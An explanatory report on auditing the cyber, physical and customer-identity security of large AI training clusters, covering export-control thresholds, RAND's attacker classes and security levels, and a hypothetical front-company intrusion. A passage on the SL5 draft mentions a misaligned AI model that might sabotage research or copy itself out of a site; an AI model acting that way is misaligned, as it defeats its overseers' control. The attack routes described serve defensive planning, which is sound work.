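# Security audits of large AI training clusters: cybersecurity, physical security and customer identity checks

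## What a security audit of an AI cluster examines

In a security audit of an AI training cluster, an independent party examines how well the site protects what it holds, judges it against stated criteria, and gives a reasoned opinion. The cluster is a large number of accelerators (chips, such as data-centre GPUs, built for training and running AI models) joined by a fast network so that they can work on one task. Training a large model on such a cluster can take weeks or months. The result is a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has a copy of the model.

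The annual audit described here would check whether an intruder could access the models, whether anyone could steal the accelerators, and whether the company running the site knows who its major customers are. The combined audit is a proposal, but companies, standards bodies and governments already do parts of it under other names.

### The parts of a cluster

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing side of a site into four zones: computing, data storage, access and management. In the computing zone, each server holds several accelerators, and the servers are housed in racks. One kind of link connects accelerators within a rack, and a second high-speed network connects the racks. Users and outside data enter through the access zone.

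During training the accelerators constantly exchange partial results, so one failed server can halt the whole run. On the biggest sites, according to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. Developers therefore save checkpoints of the partly trained model so that the run can resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. A thief who can read the storage system can steal that copy without breaking into the accelerators.

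The same analysis, from a US policy institute, highlights traffic inside the cluster. Ordinary data-centre defences concentrate on what enters and leaves, but a training cluster moves most of its data between its own machines. The volume of this traffic makes it hard to route through inspection equipment, so an intruder who is already inside meets fewer obstacles than in an office network.

An audit also examines the management plane, the separate controllers, networks and software that administrators use to start, configure and update the machines. Each server has a small extra processor, the baseboard management controller, that runs even when the main operating system is off. An administrator can use it to restart the server remotely or replace its firmware, the low-level software that runs before anything else. An attacker who takes control of it can do the same, and malicious firmware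 can remain after the operating system is reinstalled or the disk is replaced. The Foundation for American Innovation wants operators to treat the management network as the most sensitive on the site, because a break-in there can spread across the whole cluster.

All of this needs electricity and cooling, which have their own control systems. Guo and Tomlinson leave those control systems, the building, the perimeter, the supply chain and the staff to separate NIST work. The Foundation for American Innovation considers physical attack, but it analyses a site with one owner and one tenant. An auditor of a shared site has to combine the two analyses.

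### The parties, and an example site

The operator runs the data centre but does not always own the building or the chips. A tenant rents either computing power from the operator or floor space for its own servers. The model owner is the company whose weights are on the machines. It is often also a tenant, but a tenant can run someone else's model. The chip supplier sells the accelerators and usually provides their firmware. There are few chip suppliers, so operators have little bargaining power over the quality of the firmware.

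These parties have reason to distrust each other. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "Trust Dilemma" in which tenants want their data kept private, model owners want their weights protected, and the operator must guard against hostile code that tenants bring in. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026), a legal commentary on the draft, notes that NIST presents security as a shared responsibility but assigns most of it to operators. A site audit likewise mainly tests the operator's controls, the specific technical or organisational safeguards that an auditor can check.

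In a fictional example of this arrangement, a site holds 100,000 accelerators comparable to Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU. It draws about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator including servers, network and cooling. One AI developer rents 70% of the accelerators. A reseller rents 10% and sublets them to customers whom the operator may never meet. Many small tenants share the remaining 20%, and a few also rent floor space for their own equipment.

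### What the site can lose

The developer's model is the most valuable thing on the example site and the easiest to copy. In a talk on data-centre security (*Security*, 2025), Thiergart argued that the developer stands to lose more than its investment, because a thief can strip out the model's safety training and use it for any purpose. Thiergart, who co-leads a group that plans defences against the most capable states, also worries about sabotage. Someone who tampers with the training data or the model might cause a slow loss of performance that the developer mistakes for bad luck. She gave no example of such sabotage, and the theft she mentioned, by an engineer at Google, involved documents about chip design, so her case rests on what models will soon be worth to an attacker.

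Accelerators can be stolen or diverted. Diversion is the transfer of legally bought accelerators, or of their computing power, to a forbidden user. For US-controlled chips, the forbidden users are mainly Chinese companies without a licence. Chip theft is probably much easier to prevent than the theft of model weights, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out, because servers are heavy and have to be physically carried out of the building.

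The remaining loss occurs when an operator rents computing power to someone who should not have it, who can then use the chips without breaking in or moving them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, intended to prevent this for large volumes of computing. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers access through intermediaries, such as resellers.

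An example shows why one audit should cover these losses together. Suppose a front company, set up to hide a forbidden buyer, rents several hundred servers at the example site from the reseller. It rents them as bare metal, meaning whole machines with no software layer between tenant and hardware. Under a second contract, it rents floor space from the operator and installs servers that it bought legally for use at that address. Its papers are in order and it pays on time.

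The front company uses the machines it rents to attack the firmware and the management controllers. Guo and Tomlinson consider such an attack feasible for someone with full access to a bare-metal server. If the management network is poorly separated, the company can then move towards the storage where the large developer keeps its checkpoints. Meanwhile, it sends its own servers out on the pretext of repair, and they leave the country.

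Evidence of a security problem may be split among departments. For example, the sales office may hold a customer's ownership papers, the security team may have logged unusual connection attempts, and the loading dock may have a repair note. None of these records would alarm the person who holds it. An auditor who looked only at computer security might trace the connection attempts to a paying customer and accept the operator's explanation, while one who looked only at customer files would never see the attempts.

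The full chain remains hypothetical, but a recent case resembles part of it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major customer of Nvidia, faced allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties. The case differs from the full chain because Megaspeed is itself a data-centre company and the reported allegations concern chips, not attacks on fellow tenants.

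Auditing the site as a whole also helps avoid what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the entire organisation. The paper is about AI developers, but the error is as easy to make when auditing a site. Few firms can test firmware, inspect a loading dock and trace ownership through a chain of shell companies, and for such cases the paper suggests subcontracting or consortia. A combined audit also produces a single file of the site's weaknesses, which would be useful to a thief. To reduce that risk, the paper proposes showing the most sensitive material only to part of the team, on the premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

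### How an audit differs from its neighbours

One control at the example site bars tenants' machines from reaching the management network. In a self-assessment, the operator's own engineers check this control and report that it holds. They know the system best, but outsiders have to rely on the operator's report.

In certification, a certifier attests that an operator meets a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. The certifier normally carries out an audit first, so certification and auditing overlap. A certificate's value depends largely on the standard. The Foundation for American Innovation examined ISO/IEC 27001 and other common standards and concluded that they were not designed for AI training. It considers them a sound base but finds that they cover checkpoint systems too thinly. An operator could therefore hold a valid certificate even though a particular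 control had never been tested on its training network.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break in. The testers rent a machine as any tenant would and try to reach the management network from it. If they succeed, the control meant to stop them has failed. An unsuccessful attempt shows only that these testers found no way through in the time they had. An auditor would consider the result alongside network settings, access logs and interviews, then judge whether the cluster's security as a whole is adequate.

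Government inspectors have legal powers that may let them arrive unannounced, demand records and impose penalties. A private auditor has only the access that a contract or statute provides. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. An annual audit also leaves gaps, since a new tenant can move in the day after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues note that findings about AI systems can become misleading within days or weeks. They want deep periodic reviews, extra reviews after major changes or incidents, and automated monitoring in between.

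A site audit also differs from an audit of the developer whose models are there. Brundage and colleagues define a developer audit as third-party verification of the developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Such an audit would cover misuse of the models, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction. Only information security overlaps much with a site audit, which does not test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

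Neither audit covers everything in the other. The developer at the example site may also train models elsewhere, and Thiergart said in 2025 that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which a site auditor would never see. The developer's auditor has no obvious reason to ask who rents the other 30% of the machines.

### Where the idea comes from

As of early December 2026, no known law requires AI clusters to undergo an annual audit covering intrusion, theft of accelerators and the identity of tenants. Illinois passed a requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models, the most capable ones, but it applies to models, not sites, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). California regulates who may audit AI systems but does not require anyone to obtain an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent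 AI Auditors*. The BIS rule of November 2026 calls for customer checks at foreign data centres, and the NIST draft is voluntary for private firms.

The nearest official forerunner was the American Data Center Validated End-User programme, which let exporters ship chips to pre-approved data centres without a separate licence each time. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *export license exception expanded* records that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the programme would ensure high standards of physical security and cybersecurity. When the programme took effect on 2 October 2024, BIS had not publicly named any approved data centre, according to Nixon Peabody's *new data center validated end user authorization* (2024). In *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm Katten interprets the November 2026 rule as rescinding the programme.

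*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), which appeared online in July 2025, proposes a phased scheme. Developers would first submit a risk assessment before each very large training run. Governments would then tighten the rules on cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting, perhaps along the five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. The third phase would introduce data-centre audits. Auditors of the largest sites would receive detailed but anonymised usage reports, and might send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Later, inspectors would visit to look for tampering, compare their findings with the usage reports, and check that no chips were missing. In the final phase, regulators would decide whether a developer could release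 its model.

Unlike a site security audit, the audits Belfield describes are mainly meant to assure a government that nobody is conducting a secret training run; protection against intruders belongs to the preceding phase. Some of the methods still apply to a site security audit. For an international version, Belfield proposes a register of chips with random physical checks, and expects sampling to be enough because a large training site needs so many chips. For instance, if 500 of the example site's 100,000 accelerators were missing, an auditor who looked for 600 serial numbers drawn at random from the register would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the auditor draws the sample and the register has not been falsified.

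Belfield says little about vetting tenants. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and would have regulators inspect cloud providers' know-your-customer records (KYC, the steps by which a firm establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what risk it poses) together with usage logs and system settings. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) adds a measure of how much each customer has used. Twice a year providers would report to BIS or to accredited auditors a figure calculated as follows:

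Computing used = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

By this calculation, the reseller's 10,000 accelerators would perform about 10^25 operations in 30 days, assuming roughly 10^15 operations per second each and 40% utilisation. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10^25 operations, so the reseller's tenth of the site could do as much computing in two months. The figure measures how much computing a customer used but doesn't identify the customer. A customer can also spread its work over several providers, and according to the same proposal, the providers would probably need to share information to catch this.

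Operators may resist having auditors on the premises. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms-control agreements during the Cold War, and that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. Belfield therefore proposes limiting inspections to the largest clusters, and suggests that inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks.

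## Which clusters are large enough to be audited

If only the largest clusters need an annual audit, the law must define "large". Governments have so far used computing speed, electrical power and total processing performance (TPP), the measure of a chip's computing performance in US export controls. A rule could also use the number of chips or the amount spent. The choice matters because a site can be far above the threshold on one measure and below it on another.

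### What each measure counts

The most direct measure of a cluster's size is its peak operations per second, which is the manufacturer's figure for one chip multiplied by the number of chips. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025, used this measure. It required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, if its machines were in a single data centre and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

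The order did not specify the precision of those operations. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers but only half as many on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. A cluster therefore reaches 10^20 operations per second with about 50,500 H100s at 8 bits or 101,000 at 16 bits. The example site, with its 100,000 chips, is at about twice the limit at 8 bits and 1% below it at 16 bits. Developers train at both precisions, so an operator could have defended using either one.

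TPP largely removes this ambiguity, because it multiplies speed by the length of the numbers:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

For an H100 this gives 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, and the 16-bit figures give the same result. BIS counts only "dense" calculations, which excludes the doubled speeds that chip makers advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. The aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips in a group.

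However, TPP doesn't measure memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its faster memory makes it better at running large models. BIS seems to have recognised the problem. In January 2026 it eased its licensing policy for some chips bound for China, but according to the law firm Pillsbury, the policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 only if their memory bandwidth is also below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP also doesn't reflect how chips are networked, so a thousand chips in unconnected servers have the same total TPP as a thousand in one cluster.

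Outsiders can check electrical power more easily, since a site has a meter and a grid connection. But they can't tell from a power figure what the machines do. A bank's data centre may draw 20 megawatts and contain no accelerators.

Inspectors can easily count chips, but a simple count gives an old chip the same weight as a new one. It also requires a definition of a chip, because Nvidia's B200, a successor to the H100, has two pieces of silicon in one package.

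Cost is the least stable measure. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and met other conditions. Developers would have estimated the cost themselves from market prices for cloud computing. Those prices change, and large customers negotiate discounts, so two identical clusters can have different costs.

All five measures shift as chips improve, though not all in the same direction. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. The table shows how many chips of each type it takes to reach each of three thresholds. The power row is based on 1.3 kilowatts per H100 and 1.8 per B200 for servers and network, excluding cooling.

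| Threshold | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million aggregate TPP | 758 | 334 |
| 10^20 8-bit operations per second | 50,500 | 22,200 |
| 1 megawatt of computing equipment | 770 | 560 |

Fixed limits need regular revision as chips improve. A limit on speed or TPP catches smaller and smaller clusters over time, and eventually burdens companies that nobody meant to audit. A limit on power, chips or money exempts more powerful clusters each year. For example, a megawatt of B200s can do about 1.6 times as much computing as a megawatt of H100s.

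### The thresholds in law

The BIS rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Restricted companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes the threshold as a very small cluster, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would need about two years to match Belfield's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. The law firm WilmerHale also considers the threshold low. Its *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden-era framework that the new rule replaces, would have let exporters ship more than twice as much without a licence.

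The rule counts only the computing power that restricted companies can use, so the example site is not necessarily over the limit, even though 758 chips are less than 1% of its total. An operator abroad could rent all 100,000 accelerators to other customers and stay below the threshold, while a site with 800 H100s would exceed it by renting them all to one Chinese company. The executive order counted the whole cluster, whoever used it. The 12 million TPP threshold might therefore help an auditor decide which tenants deserve close attention, but it was never meant to identify large sites.

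The rule also does not clearly settle whether to combine the computing power rented by different customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s at the same site, each has access to about 7.9 million TPP, and together they have 15.8 million. Katten advises operators to keep a total for each customer group, which would at least catch one parent company renting through several subsidiaries. Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious operator would add up the TPP of all its restricted customers.

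Data centres that already provide a "significant" amount of computing to restricted companies also need a licence to continue, but the rule does not define "significant" for this purpose. WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the same 12 million TPP threshold.

BIS also points to an older control, which applies when a restricted company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. A percentage is a poor measure of size. The reseller at the example site controls only a tenth of the accelerators, but these total 158 million TPP, 13 times the new threshold.

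In the UK, the relevant measure is power. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*. The Bill appears not to have become law by early December 2026. The government was still proposing additions on 19 October, when it tabled an amendment on AI-related incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

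The Bill would bring data centres under existing cybersecurity regulations if their "rated IT load" is at least 1 megawatt. For enterprise data centres, which serve only their owner's computing needs, the threshold would be 10 megawatts. The UK government intends to adjust the scope as technology and risks change.

The UK government describes the rated load as the power supplied to installed computing equipment in normal operation, while the law firm Foot Anstey's *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill* describes it as the maximum power available for such equipment. A hall wired for 1.5 megawatts but containing only 0.8 megawatts of servers would be exempt under the government's description but covered under Foot Anstey's.

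One megawatt happens to power about as many H100s as it takes to reach 12 million TPP, but the UK threshold applies to the whole site and to any kind of computer. Singapore also passed a general data-centre law in October 2026, and about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence under it, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026). Such laws protect services that the economy depends on, so they cover many sites not used for AI training.

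The UK's higher threshold for enterprise sites makes sense for that purpose, because fewer outsiders suffer if a private data centre fails, but it is less suited to protecting models. A developer that trains only its own models in its own 8-megawatt building might count as an enterprise user and be exempt. The building could hold about 6,150 H100s, enough to repeat GPT-4's training computation in about three months at 40% utilisation.

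### Linked buildings, split ownership and other hard cases

Developers can spread one training run over several buildings. For example, a developer might use a fast link to join two data centres with 30,000 H100s each. Each data centre can perform about 5.9 × 10^19 8-bit operations per second, which is below the executive order's threshold, but together they exceed it. Because the order covered only machines in a single data centre, the developer could have argued that it had nothing to report.

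The November 2026 rule counts "linked data centres" together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer summarise the definition as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes such facilities as a single pooled resource.

The definition may be too broad. Cloud companies routinely copy data and shift work between distant sites, even when no training run spans them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS might add them together, and whether to separate the computing that serves restricted customers. A security audit could use a narrower test, combining sites only if they can work on the same training run or if administrators control them through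 the same management plane. In either case, an intruder at one site may be able to reach the models at the other.

Companies could also divide the ownership of a site. Suppose three companies each own a third of the example site but run their accelerators on one network. Each third can perform about 6.6 × 10^19 8-bit operations per second. The executive order defined a cluster by its machines and network, so the whole site would have qualified. But the duty to report fell on companies that acquired, developed or possessed a cluster, and each owner could say that it possessed only a part. An audit law could prevent this by counting all the machines on a shared network together and making their owners jointly responsible for the audit. A power threshold makes such a division harder to hide, because the three companies would probably share a substation and a cooling system.

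A colocation landlord rents out floor space, power and cooling but owns no chips. Under a rule that covers only the owners of accelerators, nobody would examine the landlord's doors, guards or power supply. The UK Bill covers the landlord even if tenants own every server, because it defines a data-centre service as providing the building and its supporting infrastructure, according to the law firm BCLP. Coverage is less certain in the US, where WilmerHale reads the BIS rule as applying to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it. A landlord whose tenants keep their servers in locked cages might argue that it does neither.

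The landlord also may not know which chips are in the cages, in which case it cannot calculate their TPP, but it does know how much electricity it supplies to each tenant. An audit law could therefore use power consumption to decide whether a colocation site needs an audit, then require large tenants to declare their chips. The landlord would be responsible for the building, and the tenants for their servers.

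Some sites only run finished models. The executive order referred to computing capacity "for training AI", so the operator of such a site might have claimed an exemption, even if the same chips could be used for training the next day. The BIS rule has no general exception for running models, but it exempts computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement. The UK threshold does not depend on what the computers are used for.

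There is little reason to exempt these sites from security audits. They hold complete copies of finished models, and they may be more exposed than training sites because they have to accept requests from the public.

### Size or value at risk

A site that runs finished models can be very valuable even if it is very small. A model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up about 400 gigabytes if each is stored in 8 bits, so it fits on a single server with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. That server has about 1% of the TPP that triggers the BIS rule. A university, by contrast, could use thousands of accelerators for weather research and have no model that a foreign intelligence service would want.

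This is the main argument for deciding by value at risk. The law could require an audit wherever a developer stores the weights of a model that is especially capable or was especially expensive to train, whatever the size of the site. The AI Diffusion Rule is a partial precedent. It placed export controls on certain model weights, though it selected them largely by size, since a model had to have taken at least 10^26 operations to train. The November 2026 rule removed that control, as Holland & Knight report.

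Outsiders can't easily verify the value of the models at a site. An inspector can read a meter, count racks and compare serial numbers with delivery records, but to value a model, the inspector would need the developer's confidential test results and would have to predict what a thief could do with the model. The developer has an incentive to give a low estimate if a high one brings an expensive audit. The value can also change suddenly when a developer copies a new model to an existing site, and the operator may not know because tenants keep their work private.

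The case for choosing sites by value rather than size is strongest for model theft. The other losses that a site audit covers depend much more on size, because a bigger site has more accelerators to steal and more computing power to rent to the wrong customer. A size threshold is therefore a reasonable general rule, with an extra rule for sites that store valuable model weights. Developers could be required to list every site where they store their most capable models, and each listed site would need at least an audit of its protection against model theft, however few chips it has. The list would depend on the developers' honesty, but an auditor of the developer could compare it with records of where the company runs its models.

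## How capable an attacker the site should withstand

Once the law has identified a site, the auditor needs to know which attackers the site should withstand. A data centre with locked doors and up-to-date software may be secure against a hobbyist but not against an intelligence agency. If an auditor calls it "secure" without naming an attacker, nobody can test the claim.

The most common scale for AI comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which sorts attackers into five classes, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and describes a security level to match each class.

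### Attackers and their methods

RAND's classes run from OC1 to OC5, where OC stands for "operational capacity". Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) kept the same definitions in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report on research secrets.

| Class | Comparable to | Time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
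| OC2 | One capable security professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state support | A year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

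The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so the same intelligence agency could mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. The most capable countries can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 ones. Insiders belong to OC3, even if they have little money or technical skill, because they have access that outsiders lack.

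RAND groups the 38 attack routes into nine categories:

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a backdoor hidden in the login software |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
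| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a small device in the building |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising equipment that the company buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

At least 15 of these routes depend on buildings, suppliers or people, so an audit that tested only computers would miss much of the list.

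RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. They rated how feasible each route is for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. They largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 but agreed much less about OC4 and OC5, for which most of the evidence is secret. Overall, they rated eight routes as probably infeasible for the three lower classes but feasible for at least one of the two higher ones. A site that is well protected against criminals may therefore have no defence against some of the methods that states use.

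In one example of the ratings, from a RAND press release (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. These figures are for a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. An operation counts as a success if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker doesn't steal them.

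Repeated attempts raise the risk. If 20 amateurs each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 88%. Real attempts are not independent, because amateurs who try the same trick tend to fail together. But a site that can probably stop one attack of a given class may still fail to stop every such attack over a year.

### The five security levels

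Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker and includes all the safeguards of the levels below it. RAND placed each safeguard at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the attack route it blocks, then adjusted each level's list with experts.

SL1 should stop amateurs. It consists of ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication, access logs and the physical security that cloud providers normally offer. SL2 should stop most opportunistic professionals. Under SL2, the developer keeps the weights on servers, not laptops, guards admit only authorised people to the data centre, and outsiders review the company's security. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

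SL3 should stop crime syndicates and insiders. The developer gives fewer people access to the weights and requires them to work through software that makes copying harder. It also runs an insider-threat programme and has two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the model.

SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies. At this level, RAND no longer relies on software alone at critical points and calls for hardware to limit how fast data can leave the weight storage. SL4 requires four independent layers of security, and SL5 requires eight. SL5 also requires a completely isolated network for weights that are not in production use and supervision of everyone who enters the storage area. RAND defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024, RAND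 considered this level impossible to achieve.

The scale measures protection against the theft of weights. A site could reach SL5 and still rent computing power to a forbidden customer.

RAND offered the 2024 security levels as guidelines, not as a compliance regime. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (RAND, 2026) makes SL3 much easier to audit by turning it into 262 controls, adapted from NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. The controls address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND expects that a company could introduce the controls within six to 12 months.

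### Planning for SL5 and protecting research secrets

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists, is trying to do the same for the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) presents a preliminary draft dated March 2026. The draft is an overlay, a set of changes that adapts the NIST catalogue to this kind of system.

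The draft assumes an OC5 attacker. It is meant mainly for a developer that has almost automated its own AI research. That developer would increasingly profit from using its best model internally rather than selling access to it, so it could accept a degree of isolation that would be impossible for a public chatbot.

The task force's draft covers research software and the data that goes into a model, as well as the model's weights and outputs. An attacker could poison the data or use the outputs to build an imitation of the model. The draft treats a misaligned AI model, which might sabotage research or copy itself out of the site, as a kind of insider, but it does not yet include specific measures against such a model.

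Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings, secure hardware and staff vetting. Chip makers, for example, need years to add security features to an accelerator. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Some requirements would affect how developers train models. For example, the most protected systems that hold a model's weights would have to be in a single facility, with a strict limit on how much data could leave over the network. According to the draft, this might make it infeasible to spread a training run over several sites.

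NIST (2026) included talks on both the SL5 overlay and RAND's SL3 standard in a July workshop, but both remain proposals.

A thief who steals research methods may be able to build many models, rather than getting just the one that stolen weights provide. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods "algorithmic insights". According to research they cite, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. With help from 20 experts, they identified 44 ways to steal insights, in the same nine categories. Six of the 44 are new, including coaxing secrets out of an employee in conversation, recruiting former staff, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

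Insights are harder to contain than weights, which are large files that can stay on a few servers. An insight may be in code, chat messages, slides and the memories of many researchers, and a few sentences may be enough to pass it on. The report's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) therefore depend mainly on dividing up knowledge so that few people know everything. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 makes these divisions formal, and ISL4 enforces them with encryption. ISL5 bans remote work on insights, and the company may also restrict travel and house staff on site.

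A data centre auditor can examine the training code stored there, but not what researchers discuss at conferences. A high security level at the site is therefore weak evidence that the developer's research is secure.

### The levels that companies have reached

AI companies' statements mostly describe what they intend to withstand. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had adopted the ASL-3 security standard, which was designed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. It was not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. By this description, ASL-3 covers somewhat less than RAND's SL3, which includes insiders.

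In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo criticised two other companies' security promises as they stood in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI promised no specific security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo co-wrote RAND's 2024 report and advocates SL5. The companies may have changed their plans since.

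The most recent outside estimate comes from a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026. The newspaper's two unnamed sources put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately commented. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully" at SL3 (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*).

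This evidence is thin and concerns whole companies rather than particular clusters, but the estimates are consistent with what Anthropic said about itself in 2025. If they are right, two of the leading developers can stop most criminals but not a capable state. RAND thinks a company can introduce the SL3 controls within a year, so long construction times would not excuse a developer that remains below that level.

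### The case for SL4 or SL5

The argument that the largest clusters need SL4 or SL5 has three premises:

1. The contents of these clusters are valuable enough to justify a major state operation.
2. Capable states can defeat ordinary commercial security.
3. Operators cannot upgrade a site quickly once the need becomes obvious.

If all three are true, operators should start preparing before a state attacks.

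The evidence that states want the contents of training clusters is mostly indirect. Arnold considers it very likely that Chinese intelligence services are targeting American AI companies, because China has a record of stealing from technology firms (*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, 2025). The head of Strider believes that big technology companies are targets "in the same way" as countries (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026), but Strider sells intelligence about such threats and so has an interest in that view. Neither article establishes that a state has attacked a training cluster. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that states aren't interested, but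 the secrecy also makes their interest hard to confirm.

A more concrete reason emerged in December 2026. Gupta reports that US officials had disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that can break some encryption standards protecting banks, communications and national security information. The officials did not consider the risk immediate and widespread, according to Daily Sabah, but an intelligence agency would have an obvious use for such software.

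The cost of an attack suggests that this premise supports SL4 better than SL5. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train. An OC4 operation, at up to $10 million, would be a cheap way to obtain such a model. An OC5 operation could cost $1 billion, almost 13 times as much as training it. Newer models cost more to train, which narrows the gap, but a state would probably spend $1 billion only on something it couldn't build or buy. To attract an OC5 operation, a cluster would also have to be among the handful of targets that a top state cares about most, while being among the top hundred or so would be enough to attract an OC4 operation.

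States have a strong record of defeating commercial security. RAND lists Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. Ordinary data-centre standards also neglect some of the methods states use. The Foundation for American Innovation found that, outside classified settings, these standards rarely recommend enough protection against emanations, which are signals that equipment gives off and that a spy may be able to read.

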